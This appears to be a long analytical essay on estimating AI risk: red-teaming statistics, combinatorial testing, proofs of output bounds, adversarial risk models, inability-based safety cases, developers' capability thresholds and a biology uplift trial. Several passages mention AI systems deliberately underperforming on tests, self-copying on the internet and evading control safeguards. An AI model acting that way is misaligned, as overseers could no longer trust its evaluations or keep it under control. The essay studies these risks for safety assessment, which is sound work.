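These figures all assume that tests are drawn at random, but a skilled tester can do better. Kaur imagines a team of experts who could get 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones to produce something harmful. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe models responded harmfully to one random prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones to one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 random prompts without a harmful response to provide the same evidence. The team's percentages are invented, and the method's weakness is that someone has to measure the real ones by trying the team's techniques on a model known to have the harmful ability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models, but hardly any publish the success rate.

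Testers of ordinary software have a more systematic approach. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must coincide for a program to fail. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, two conditions must coincide, and a tester who tries every pair of settings will find the fault without trying every combination of all the settings.

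The failures studied each depended on only a few conditions. Among 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to judge, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and none needed more than four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, now reports on its page *Our Research Program* that the maximum across thousands of failure reports is also six.

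Combinatorial testing makes an enormous input space manageable. A device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations. There are 48,450,000 ways to choose four inputs and a setting for each, but a single test covers 4,845 of them, so about 20,000 well-chosen tests can cover them all. If no fault needs more than four conditions, those tests will trigger every fault that testing all 10²⁰ combinations would. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but says it can't guarantee finding every defect.

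Kuhn and colleagues noted that combinatorial testing suits inputs with a few distinct values and may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events. Prompts have many possible values, and conversations are sequences of events. If each token position counts as an input with 100,000 settings, covering all pairs takes at least 10¹⁰ tests and covering all triples at least 10¹⁵. Testers of language models therefore have to choose broader factors, such as the topic, tone or format of the request.

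Several groups have used combinatorial testing. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, apply it to multiple-choice questions. *STELLAR* (2026) compares its own search method against tests of all four-way combinations, because covering every combination of its features was infeasible. Interactions between factors matter. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varied the output format, persona and urgency of programming requests across 27 conditions. In OpenAI's older GPT-4o family, three constraints together lowered the score by 3 to 12 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects.

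That experiment could cover all 27 conditions because its designers had already chosen the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, shows how much depends on this choice. If the tester treats the altered image as one factor and the altered text as another, testing all pairs means testing every combination. Treating the type and severity of each alteration as separate factors allows a smaller set of tests to cover all pairs, but that set guarantees less. Neither approach covers a factor that nobody thought of, which is the same problem as the missing scenario. NIST's rule comes from studies of conventional software between 1999 and 2004, so the limit of six conditions may not hold for language models.

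### Testing small components completely

Some software is small enough to test on every input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimated that a 32-core computer could take less than a day to test all of the about 134 million input combinations for a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags. For a larger program that monitors a machine and shuts it down in an emergency, testing every input that should trigger a shutdown may be enough.

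Nobody can test a language model this way, but the method may work for the software around it. In the earlier fraud example, the bank's $5,000 limit on transfers to new payees has only two inputs, the amount and a flag for whether the payee is new. For amounts up to $1 million, counted in cents, there are 200 million cases, which would take under six hours to test at the speed Ashmore reports. The result would hold for any prompt, as long as the flag was correct and the AI agent had no other way to move the money.

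### Proof in place of testing

Formal verification avoids sampling. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every input. Littlewood notes that the proof may contain a mistake, the program may be too large or complex to analyse, and the specification may not capture what people wanted. At Sizewell B, engineers carried out what was then the largest software analysis of its kind, but they could not analyse some of the more complex code.

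Littlewood's proposal is to combine testing with proof. Suppose tests show that a complex main system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and that engineers are 99% sure a simple backup has no flaws at all. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that both systems fail on a given demand is at most

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

Testing the whole arrangement to that level would take millions of demands. Independence is also easier to accept here than for rival versions of one program, because the second figure concerns whether the backup has any flaw rather than which inputs it fails on. The bank's transfer rule could serve as this kind of backup because the harm depends on a number that a simple program can check. No simple program can check whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous.

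Researchers have begun to prove properties of language models themselves. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work on models of this type mostly concerned robustness to adversarial changes in the input, not the probability of rare failures. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt breaks a rule.

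Their program builds a tree of possible responses, one token at a time, and always extends the most likely unfinished one. When a response is complete, an automatic checker decides whether it breaks the rule. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a combined probability of 70%, the violations 5% and the unfinished responses 25%. The chance of an acceptable response is then between 70% and 95%. Extending more responses narrows the range, and the range is valid whenever the user stops the program.

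The researchers tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. With the 32-token limit, checking each prompt took about two minutes. For one model and a rule against toxic language, the program certified 93 of 300 prompts as risky and 74 as safe, and left 133 undecided. On average, 22% of the probability remained unresolved, spread over responses that were each very unlikely. A prompt counted as safe if at least 90% of the probability went to acceptable responses, which allows a failure rate of up to 10%, far above one in a million.

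Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes much more computation for longer responses. They also acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so each guarantee covers only what the chosen checker detects. For toxicity, the checker was another machine-learning model.

The method removes the need to sample responses to a given prompt, but the prompts themselves still have to be sampled. The researchers drew 300 at random for each task and used the same kind of statistics as the rule of three to generalize from them. With 95% confidence, every model was risky on at least 42% of the prompts built to extract private email addresses. This is good evidence that the models were unsafe in that setting. Showing that a model is safe would require evidence about prompts outside the 300, and an estimate based on the sample would apply only if users sent similar prompts.

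## Adversaries who search for what a risk model omits

Attackers choose their routes in response to defences, so a probability estimated before the defender acts may not hold afterwards. A burglar who finds the front door locked will try the windows. The owner's estimate of the risk at each window may have been right before the lock was fitted, but it is now too low.

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2008 report to the US government, gives the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 as an example. In its account, terrorists checked the bag containing the bomb at Malta, where security was minimal. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport because staff assumed someone had done so in Malta. A bomb in a suitcase was a familiar threat, but the attackers had found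 an unguarded route for it.

### Two targets and one budget

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show with a small example how a defender can go wrong. An attacker who cares only about succeeding can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and both sides know these figures. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000.

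A conventional analysis predicts attack B, because 60% is better than 30%, and recommends spending everything there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. With no defence, the expected number of deaths is

0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 720,000

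Defending B heavily saves 900,000 lives whenever B is the target, so it saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 on average. Splitting the budget saves 800,000 lives in any successful attack:

(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting is better by 36,000 lives, although it gives less protection to the more likely target. The attacker might also be able to investigate both attacks and then choose A if it would work, B if only B would work, and neither if both would fail. The table gives the expected deaths in each case.

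| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether A and B would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy at B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light at both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is right only in the first column, unless the attacker's research is too weak to change whether A or B looks better. For example, if research could move B's chance of success only to 80% or 40%, and A's only to 35% or 25%, B would look better whatever the attacker found.

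In the middle column, the conventional analysis predicts 60,000 deaths once the defences at B are in place, but the true figure is 180,000. Two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from attack A, which the analysis gave a probability of zero. A accounted for only a sixth of the risk before the defender spent anything, and its share grew because the defences removed most of the risk in the model but did not reduce the risk from A.

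This happens even though the attacker ignores the defences. An attacker who could see them and wanted to kill as many people as possible would respond to heavy protection at B by always choosing A, even after learning that B would work. Expected deaths would then be 300,000, whereas splitting the budget would keep them at 144,000.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which compares defences by their worst result across all the probabilities that the defender can't rule out. In the table, the worst result is 342,000 deaths for heavy defence at B and 144,000 for light defence at both, so the defender should split the budget. The defender can use this method without forecasting what the attacker will learn, but must know that attack A exists.

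### Estimates that alter the risk

An attacker may also read the risk analysis. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker chooses the third, because the defender has probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two look too hard. The ranking is self-defeating, since the two attacks it puts first now have no chance of happening.

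A less confident attacker might instead try whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and a random one would have been just as accurate. The same expert ranking could therefore be right or wrong depending on how the attacker used it. Keeping the analysis secret prevents both problems, but it doesn't help in the two-target example, where the attacker never sees the defender's estimates.

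Records of past attacks can also mislead, because they reflect the attackers' choices. Brown and Cox invented the following data.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is about twice as likely as type A to succeed for either group, and it looks weak in the totals only because skilled attackers have rarely tried it. A defender who has only the totals in the bottom row will conclude that type A is four times as likely to succeed and will strengthen the defences against it. If skilled attackers then switch to type B, their success rate will almost double. Reports of AI misuse could mislead in the same way if a method looked harmless because only beginners had used it.

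### The dispute over bioterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied PRA to terrorism on a large scale in its 2006 assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by the risk that terrorists would use them. The method was based on studies of nuclear reactor safety. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes an event tree that followed an attack through 17 stages, including the terrorists' choice of target and the authorities' chances of stopping them. Experts supplied probabilities for every branch. Each pathogen's tree could in theory have up to 350 million paths, but many ended early, for instance because the authorities intercepted the attackers. The largest tree DHS reported had 192,928 scenarios.

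The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) terrorism risk assessment had one of the longest lists of scenarios of any risk model. The National Research Council reviewed it at DHS's request, and one of the council's main objections was that the event tree treated a terrorist's decisions as random events, like earthquakes. The reviewing committee wrote that the probability of an intelligent adversary's decision should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also found mathematical errors and needless complexity, and recommended in 2008 that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

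Five members of the committee restated the criticism for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the method before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The experts would have assigned one small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to planes as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

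A risk model can multiply small probabilities without error if it adds up the results for every target and weapon, as a full event tree does, and accounts for the link between the attacker's choice and the damage. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people at one of 100 equally accessible targets and 100 people at each of the other 99. Attackers who choose at random kill 199 people per attack on average, while attackers who choose the worst target kill 10,000, about 50 times as many. A model that assumes random choice would therefore underestimate the harm from these attackers even though it lists all 100 targets.

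DHS (2008) rejected the criticism. Its officials said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and how they make decisions. They also thought the committee's alternatives overestimated terrorists' foresight. A model in which attackers always cause the most deaths assumes they know which early choices lead to that result, yet the US government could not always predict this itself after a decade of work on such models. A simpler decision analysis, which DHS had run alongside the event tree, confirmed 75–80% of the rankings.

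DHS also commissioned a poll of risk experts and concluded from it that assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions was at worst a matter of scientific debate. The experts DHS listed include Garrick, who had helped define risk as a set of triplets.

Barry Ezell, who had helped conduct the poll, defended PRA with four colleagues in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered hazards. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do.

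The two-target example supports part of each position. A defender who knows that the attacker can investigate B can calculate a 40% chance of an attempt on A without knowing what the investigation will reveal. With that figure in an event tree, the defender would choose the right defence. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may later learn, and want them to do so. The serious difficulty arises when defenders don't know what an attacker can find out.

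DHS kept the assessment in use. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later reported that officials had updated the data on eight biological agents since 2010. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, complained instead that DHS concentrated on severe scenarios and vulnerabilities and gave too little attention to what was known about terrorists' intentions and abilities. A model that assumes the worst possible attacker could add to that problem.

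### Models in which the attacker chooses

The committee's alternatives calculate the attacker's decision instead of asking experts for its probability. In the defender-attacker-defender model, the defender first invests in protection that the attacker can see. The attacker then chooses the attack that will do the most damage, and the defender limits the damage with whatever is already in place. If d is the defence and a the attack, the defender looks for

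min over d of max over a of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a)]

For each defence, this method finds the attack that leaves the most damage after mitigation. It then selects the defence with the least damage in its worst case.

A defender who plans for the deadliest attack doesn't have to be right about the attacker's aims, because an attacker who wants something other than maximum deaths will choose an attack that kills the same number of people or fewer. But planning this way may be expensive. If real terrorists can't carry out the deadliest attack, or don't know it is the deadliest, some of the money would have done more good elsewhere. The National Academies also describe a game-theoretic version for a smallpox attack, and warn that treating one side's loss as the other's gain is "at best an approximation".

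Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, developed a version that keeps probabilities for what neither side controls, such as whether an attack goes as planned or is detected. They demonstrated it on invented bioterrorism data, so this doesn't show how well the model predicts real attackers. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), Parnell says that modeling an adversary's objectives gives more insight than "exhaustively enumerating probabilities on all the possible actions they could take".

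These models still need a set of possible attacks, and the maximum in the formula covers only the attacks in that set. Similarly, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a reliable analysis needs an "in principle complete" description of the ways the present could lead to the outcomes of concern.

An analyst can sometimes meet this demand by defining the set by a feature all its members share, as the bank's transfer limit did in the fraud example. A vaccine stockpile can reduce deaths after the release of a particular pathogen, even if no one listed the building where it happened, but not if the release involves a different pathogen or a strain the vaccine doesn't protect against.

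### Does adaptation put most of the risk outside the model?

It is tempting to argue that because attackers look for gaps, most of the risk must lie in the gaps. How far this is true depends on how much searching they can do. Suppose that defenders have listed and guarded 90% of the workable routes to some harm, and that attackers take an unguarded route whenever they find one. If each route an attacker examines has an independent 10% chance of being unguarded, the chance of finding at least one among k routes is

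1 − 0.9ᵏ

If defenders have guarded 90% of the routes, an attacker who examines one has a 10% chance of finding a gap, the same as a random failure. With seven routes the chance is 52%, and with 20 it is 88%. If defenders have guarded 99% of the routes, an attacker has to examine 69 to have an even chance, so a better list makes the search longer even if the list is never complete. The unlisted routes therefore account for most attacks only if searching takes little effort relative to the size of the gap.

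Real attackers often search very little for new methods. The National Academies' chapter on improving the assessment points out that terrorists lack the resources to develop weapons from every major pathogen. Criminals can copy a method that already works, and attackers exploit only a small share of known software flaws. An attacker who reuses an old method is probably using one that the defenders have listed.

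Some potential attackers also give up. According to the same chapter, even terrorists willing to die in an attack fear capture, so a visible risk of detection may discourage them. PRA for machines doesn't include deterrence, because parts such as pumps don't respond to threats. As defences improve, attackers may have to spread their efforts over more options, which gives the authorities more chances to catch them.

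The unmodeled share of the risk can also grow while the total risk falls. In the two-target example, heavy defence at B raised attack A's share from one-sixth to two-thirds but cut total expected deaths from 720,000 to 180,000. A defender who had refused to act on an incomplete model would have been much worse off. But it would be wrong to report the remaining risk as 60,000, because that figure leaves out attack A.

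Because attackers adapt, it is dangerous to treat a scenario's probability as fixed, even if the list of scenarios is complete. This adaptation makes missing scenarios dominate the risk only when an attacker can search for them, has a reason to prefer them and has no easier route on the list.

### What red-teaming adds for AI

Developers can look for the gaps before attackers do by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The National Academies' chapter recommended red-teaming to DHS as a relatively inexpensive way to learn what planners had overlooked. The chapter also noted that red-teaming reveals vulnerabilities but does not show how to divide a budget between defences.

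Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that attacks meant to draw harmful answers from general-purpose AI had become more difficult but still sometimes succeeded.

The extra difficulty matters less when an attacker can easily try again. Suppose better safeguards cut the success rate from one attempt in 100 to one in 1,000. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 of them has a 99% chance of at least one success before the improvement and a 39% chance after. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is back to 99%. Someone typing prompts by hand may not manage ten times as many attempts, but a program easily can unless the provider notices and closes the account.

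A success rate also doesn't show how often testers find new kinds of attack. One repair may prevent most of 1,000 successful attacks if 900 of them use the same trick, but it will prevent very few if those 900 all use different tricks. A Good-Turing estimate of how often new tricks will appear would require a count of the tricks seen only once, but Kaur found that developers rarely publish even the numbers of failures and trials.

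Even a falling rate of discovery would need careful interpretation. Human testers learn from one another's successes, so estimates based on their work may be too low, like those for fuzzers that improve as they search. If testers find fewer attacks each month, the developer has learned something about the current system and the methods those testers know, but an attacker may have more time or may wait for the next version.

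## Whether a few necessary capabilities bound the risk

Searching for an unguarded route doesn't help an attacker if every route requires something the attacker can't get. In the fraud example, every deception requires a transfer out of the firm's bank account.

### One condition in place of a list

Let H be a harm and C a condition without which H can't happen. Every case of H is then also a case of C, so

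P(H) ≤ P(C)

The inequality doesn't include the number of paths to H, so the limit is the same however many there are, and it covers paths nobody has thought of.

Suppose the bank's staff can approve exceptions to its $5,000 limit on transfers to new payees, and wrongly do so in one fraud attempt in 10,000. Let H be the event that a fraudster receives $50,000 in a single transfer. If H requires an exception, its probability is at most 0.0001 per attempt, whatever story the fraudster tells. Without the limit, the chance of losing $50,000 in the event tree was 0.009.

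Now suppose the analyst overlooked something. A fraudster can persuade the firm to change the account number it holds for an existing supplier, and the bank doesn't treat that supplier as new. If u is the probability that the harm happens without C, then

P(H) = P(H and C) + P(H and not C) ≤ P(C) + u

With u = 0.002, the limit rises from 0.0001 to 0.0021, and the overlooked route accounts for 95% of it. Making the bank's staff ten times more careful would lower the limit only to 0.00201. There is still an unmodeled remainder, now called u, and the analyst has to estimate it as before, perhaps by multiplying a 10% chance that such a route exists by a 2% chance that an attempt through it succeeds.

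The analyst still gains something, because the claim that C is always necessary may be easier to defend than the claim that a list is complete. How much easier depends on why C seems necessary. Money stolen from an account must leave it, by definition. But the assumption that the bank would treat the fraudster as a new payee was only a guess about how frauds work.

A necessary condition also has to be rare to put a useful bound on the risk. Every fraudulent email requires the ability to write, but nearly all language models can write, so P(C) is close to one and the inequality barely limits the risk estimate.

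### Inability arguments

People can commit fraud and attack computers without AI, so for an AI developer, H is harm that would not have happened without the system. C is the system's ability to do what the harm requires. An inability argument is an argument that the system lacks this ability.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes steps for building a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The developer first names the unacceptable outcomes. A red team then works out how users, or the AI system itself, could bring them about if the system had no restrictions. Testing those strategies directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safe proxy tasks that any system capable of the strategies should also be able to do. In one example, the strategy is for an AI system to support itself and copy itself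 on the internet, and the proxy task is to open an account on an online marketplace for small jobs.

Developers then train the model on demonstrations of the proxy tasks to bring out any hidden ability. If the model still fails, they conclude that it can't carry out the strategies either. They also have to show that this training reliably reveals what the model can do, and that the model won't acquire the ability while in use.

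The argument begins with a list of strategies, and Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors". They require only that the red team be about as good as the attackers at finding strategies. This is weaker than requiring a complete list, since a strategy that nobody finds does no harm, but it is harder to meet when the AI system might itself devise strategies.

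Clymer and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. If a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous tasks, it will probably fail at strategies the red team missed. They judge GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and readers can agree without a list of scenarios. Arguing from general weakness is the best answer to the problem of completeness because it covers unlisted paths as well as listed ones, but it works only for weak models. Clymer and colleagues expect a system able to automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous abilities.

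*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks. Each of its scenarios, called "risk models", combines an attacker, a method and a target. One concerns a "technical non-expert" who uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are exercises in breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden string of characters. The AI model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

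Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the easiest scenarios. They reason that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This could make much of the listing unnecessary, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI. A model that fails at a step a novice could do may still be very good at something few experts can do, such as checking millions of lines of code for one rare mistake.

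Goemans and colleagues treat novel attacks separately. All attacks are either conventional or novel, so the division is complete by definition, like Kaplan and Garrick's row labelled "other". But developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined. They propose that developers watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears and take the system offline in an emergency. They point out that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for download. In the inequality, the tests limit P(C), and u depends on how quickly the developer responds.

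### Where the thresholds come from

Developers use the same logic when they set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them, and proposed some criteria. A "tripwire" capability should have a plausible connection to harm, call for safeguards that take time to prepare, and be likely to appear fairly soon. It should carry a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. Its description should also be precise enough to guide test design.

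Karnofsky ended up with six capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for advising people without expertise and one for helping a state with moderate resources. Two concern cyberattacks, one for helping states and one for finding or using valuable software flaws much faster. The other two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective and automating research on AI itself. He pairs each capability with a "limit eval", the hardest test that developers could in principle run and base decisions on, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Limit evals would be difficult and expensive, so developers would also need cheaper tests, chosen so that a model that fails them would probably fail the limit eval too.

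To set the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm, then looks for the minimal capabilities a model would need to do so. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches no threshold, reasoning that it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to such harm.

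OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI (2026), the framework remained the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026. In each category, OpenAI distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. As Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, the test under Anthropic's policy was whether a model would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, compares twelve developers' policies, including Anthropic's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds among their shared components.

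Necessary capabilities were meant to avoid the need to list scenarios, yet Google identifies them by analysing the scenarios it can foresee. The method can still cover scenarios that weren't on the original list. Suppose the analysts considered only an attack on a power grid, and concluded that the attacker needs help finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. A model that can't give this help also can't enable an attack on a hospital that depends on the same kind of flaw, even if the analysts never considered hospitals. But the threshold doesn't cover an attacker who persuades a hospital employee to reveal a password.

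Whether a capability is necessary also depends on who the attacker is. Amateurs need advice that a state with its own scientists does not, which is presumably why Karnofsky has a tripwire for each. Google's main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns actors with low to medium resources, so a model below it could still save a well-funded weapons programme some time. OpenAI's Critical level has a different problem, because nobody can list all the new paths to harm that a model might create.

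Some harms don't require any particular capability. A model that invents a drug allergy while summarizing a patient's records does so because it lacks an ability, so showing that a model is incapable of something would not rule out this kind of harm. Other harms build up from ordinary uses. At $50,000 each, 200,000 invoice frauds would cost $10 billion, Karnofsky's lower figure, although each needs only a convincing email. Karnofsky leaves fraud out because banks would probably react to early cases before the losses grew that large. That forecast may well be right, but it depends on how banks respond rather than on what the model can do.

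The developers' treatment of persuasion shows how hard it is to set a threshold for gradual social harm. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, through rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Capability thresholds are much better suited to harms that begin when a model becomes able to do something new than to harms that grow with the number of users.

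### What a failed test shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests give a lower limit on what a model can do, but not the upper limit that an inability argument needs. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have one that the testers didn't find out how to use.

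Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In an early test, the model exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave it better scaffolding, software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work. The same model exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them when allowed several attempts. If a developer had set a threshold at 50%, the model would have seemed safely below it after the first test.

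Clymer and colleagues had already identified this problem, and they ask developers either to leave a margin large enough for improvements in scaffolding or to monitor these improvements and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may be partly competent at several steps of a dangerous task and learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

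If a test doesn't find an ability, that is still evidence that the model lacks it, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the test never reports an ability the model lacks. The last two columns give the chance that the model has the ability after the test has found nothing, for two starting estimates of that chance.

| Chance that the test would reveal the ability | Starting estimate 10% | Starting estimate 50% |
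|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If experts think a model is 10% likely to have the ability, and it fails a test that would reveal the ability in nine out of ten models that have it, P(C) falls to 1.1%. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the probability of catastrophe. To meet that limit, the developer would also have to show that a model with the ability would lead to catastrophe at most about one time in eleven. As models improve, experts will start from higher estimates, and the same test result will provide less reassurance. The developer can compensate with a better test, but first has to know how good the test is.

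Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about ruling out misuse than about ruling out harm from AI systems acting on their own, because for misuse the testers only have to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do. The testers may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state, and they lose most of their advantage if the weights become public.

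Google uses a similar comparison for AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into speeding up that research than it does, so it treats its own progress as evidence of what its models can contribute. This reasoning is sound for the AI research threshold, but it doesn't extend to weapons or cyberattacks. Google warns that other actors may work much harder to draw out a model's capabilities than Google works to assess the risk.

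An AI system acting on its own might use abilities that its testers missed, or deliberately perform badly on tests. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. The weapons risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Training a model on demonstrations makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but people can't demonstrate tasks that nobody knows how to do.

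### Thresholds that models have reached

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and would have to abandon them once models crossed the thresholds. OpenAI's record in cybersecurity fits this prediction. In August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High but could not rule out the Critical level for the upcoming model Astra.

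A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company chose to act as if the model might have the capability.

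In biology, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold.

If P(C) may be large, the inequality no longer shows that the risk is low, and the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the system from causing the harm. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. OpenAI's response to the Astra results included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring that can interrupt risky actions. The company also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

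A control argument, which relies on safeguards, is harder to make than an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model lacks the ability, no one can get it by stealing the model or trying more prompts. Safeguards protect only the copies that the developer runs, and they have to withstand every workaround an attacker might find. The developer must again list strategies, this time for evading the safeguards, and again can't be sure the list is complete.

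A developer can also argue that its model adds little to the risk because others are just as dangerous. When a model reaches one of Google's thresholds, the company considers whether comparable public models have weaker safeguards. This comparison helps a company decide whether to release one model, but it doesn't measure the combined risk from all models. Ten developers could each say truthfully that their model made almost no difference, even if the ten models together had made an attack much more likely.

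### Do language models help novices in a laboratory?

Studies in which people attempt a task with and without AI come closer to measuring how much a model helps than question-and-answer tests do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

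Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on steps in virology. The main measure was whether they completed the three tasks that formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial supports an inability argument less well than it seems to, because so few people finished that it could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

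Other results point towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. However, participants with AI thought less of its help as the weeks went on, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

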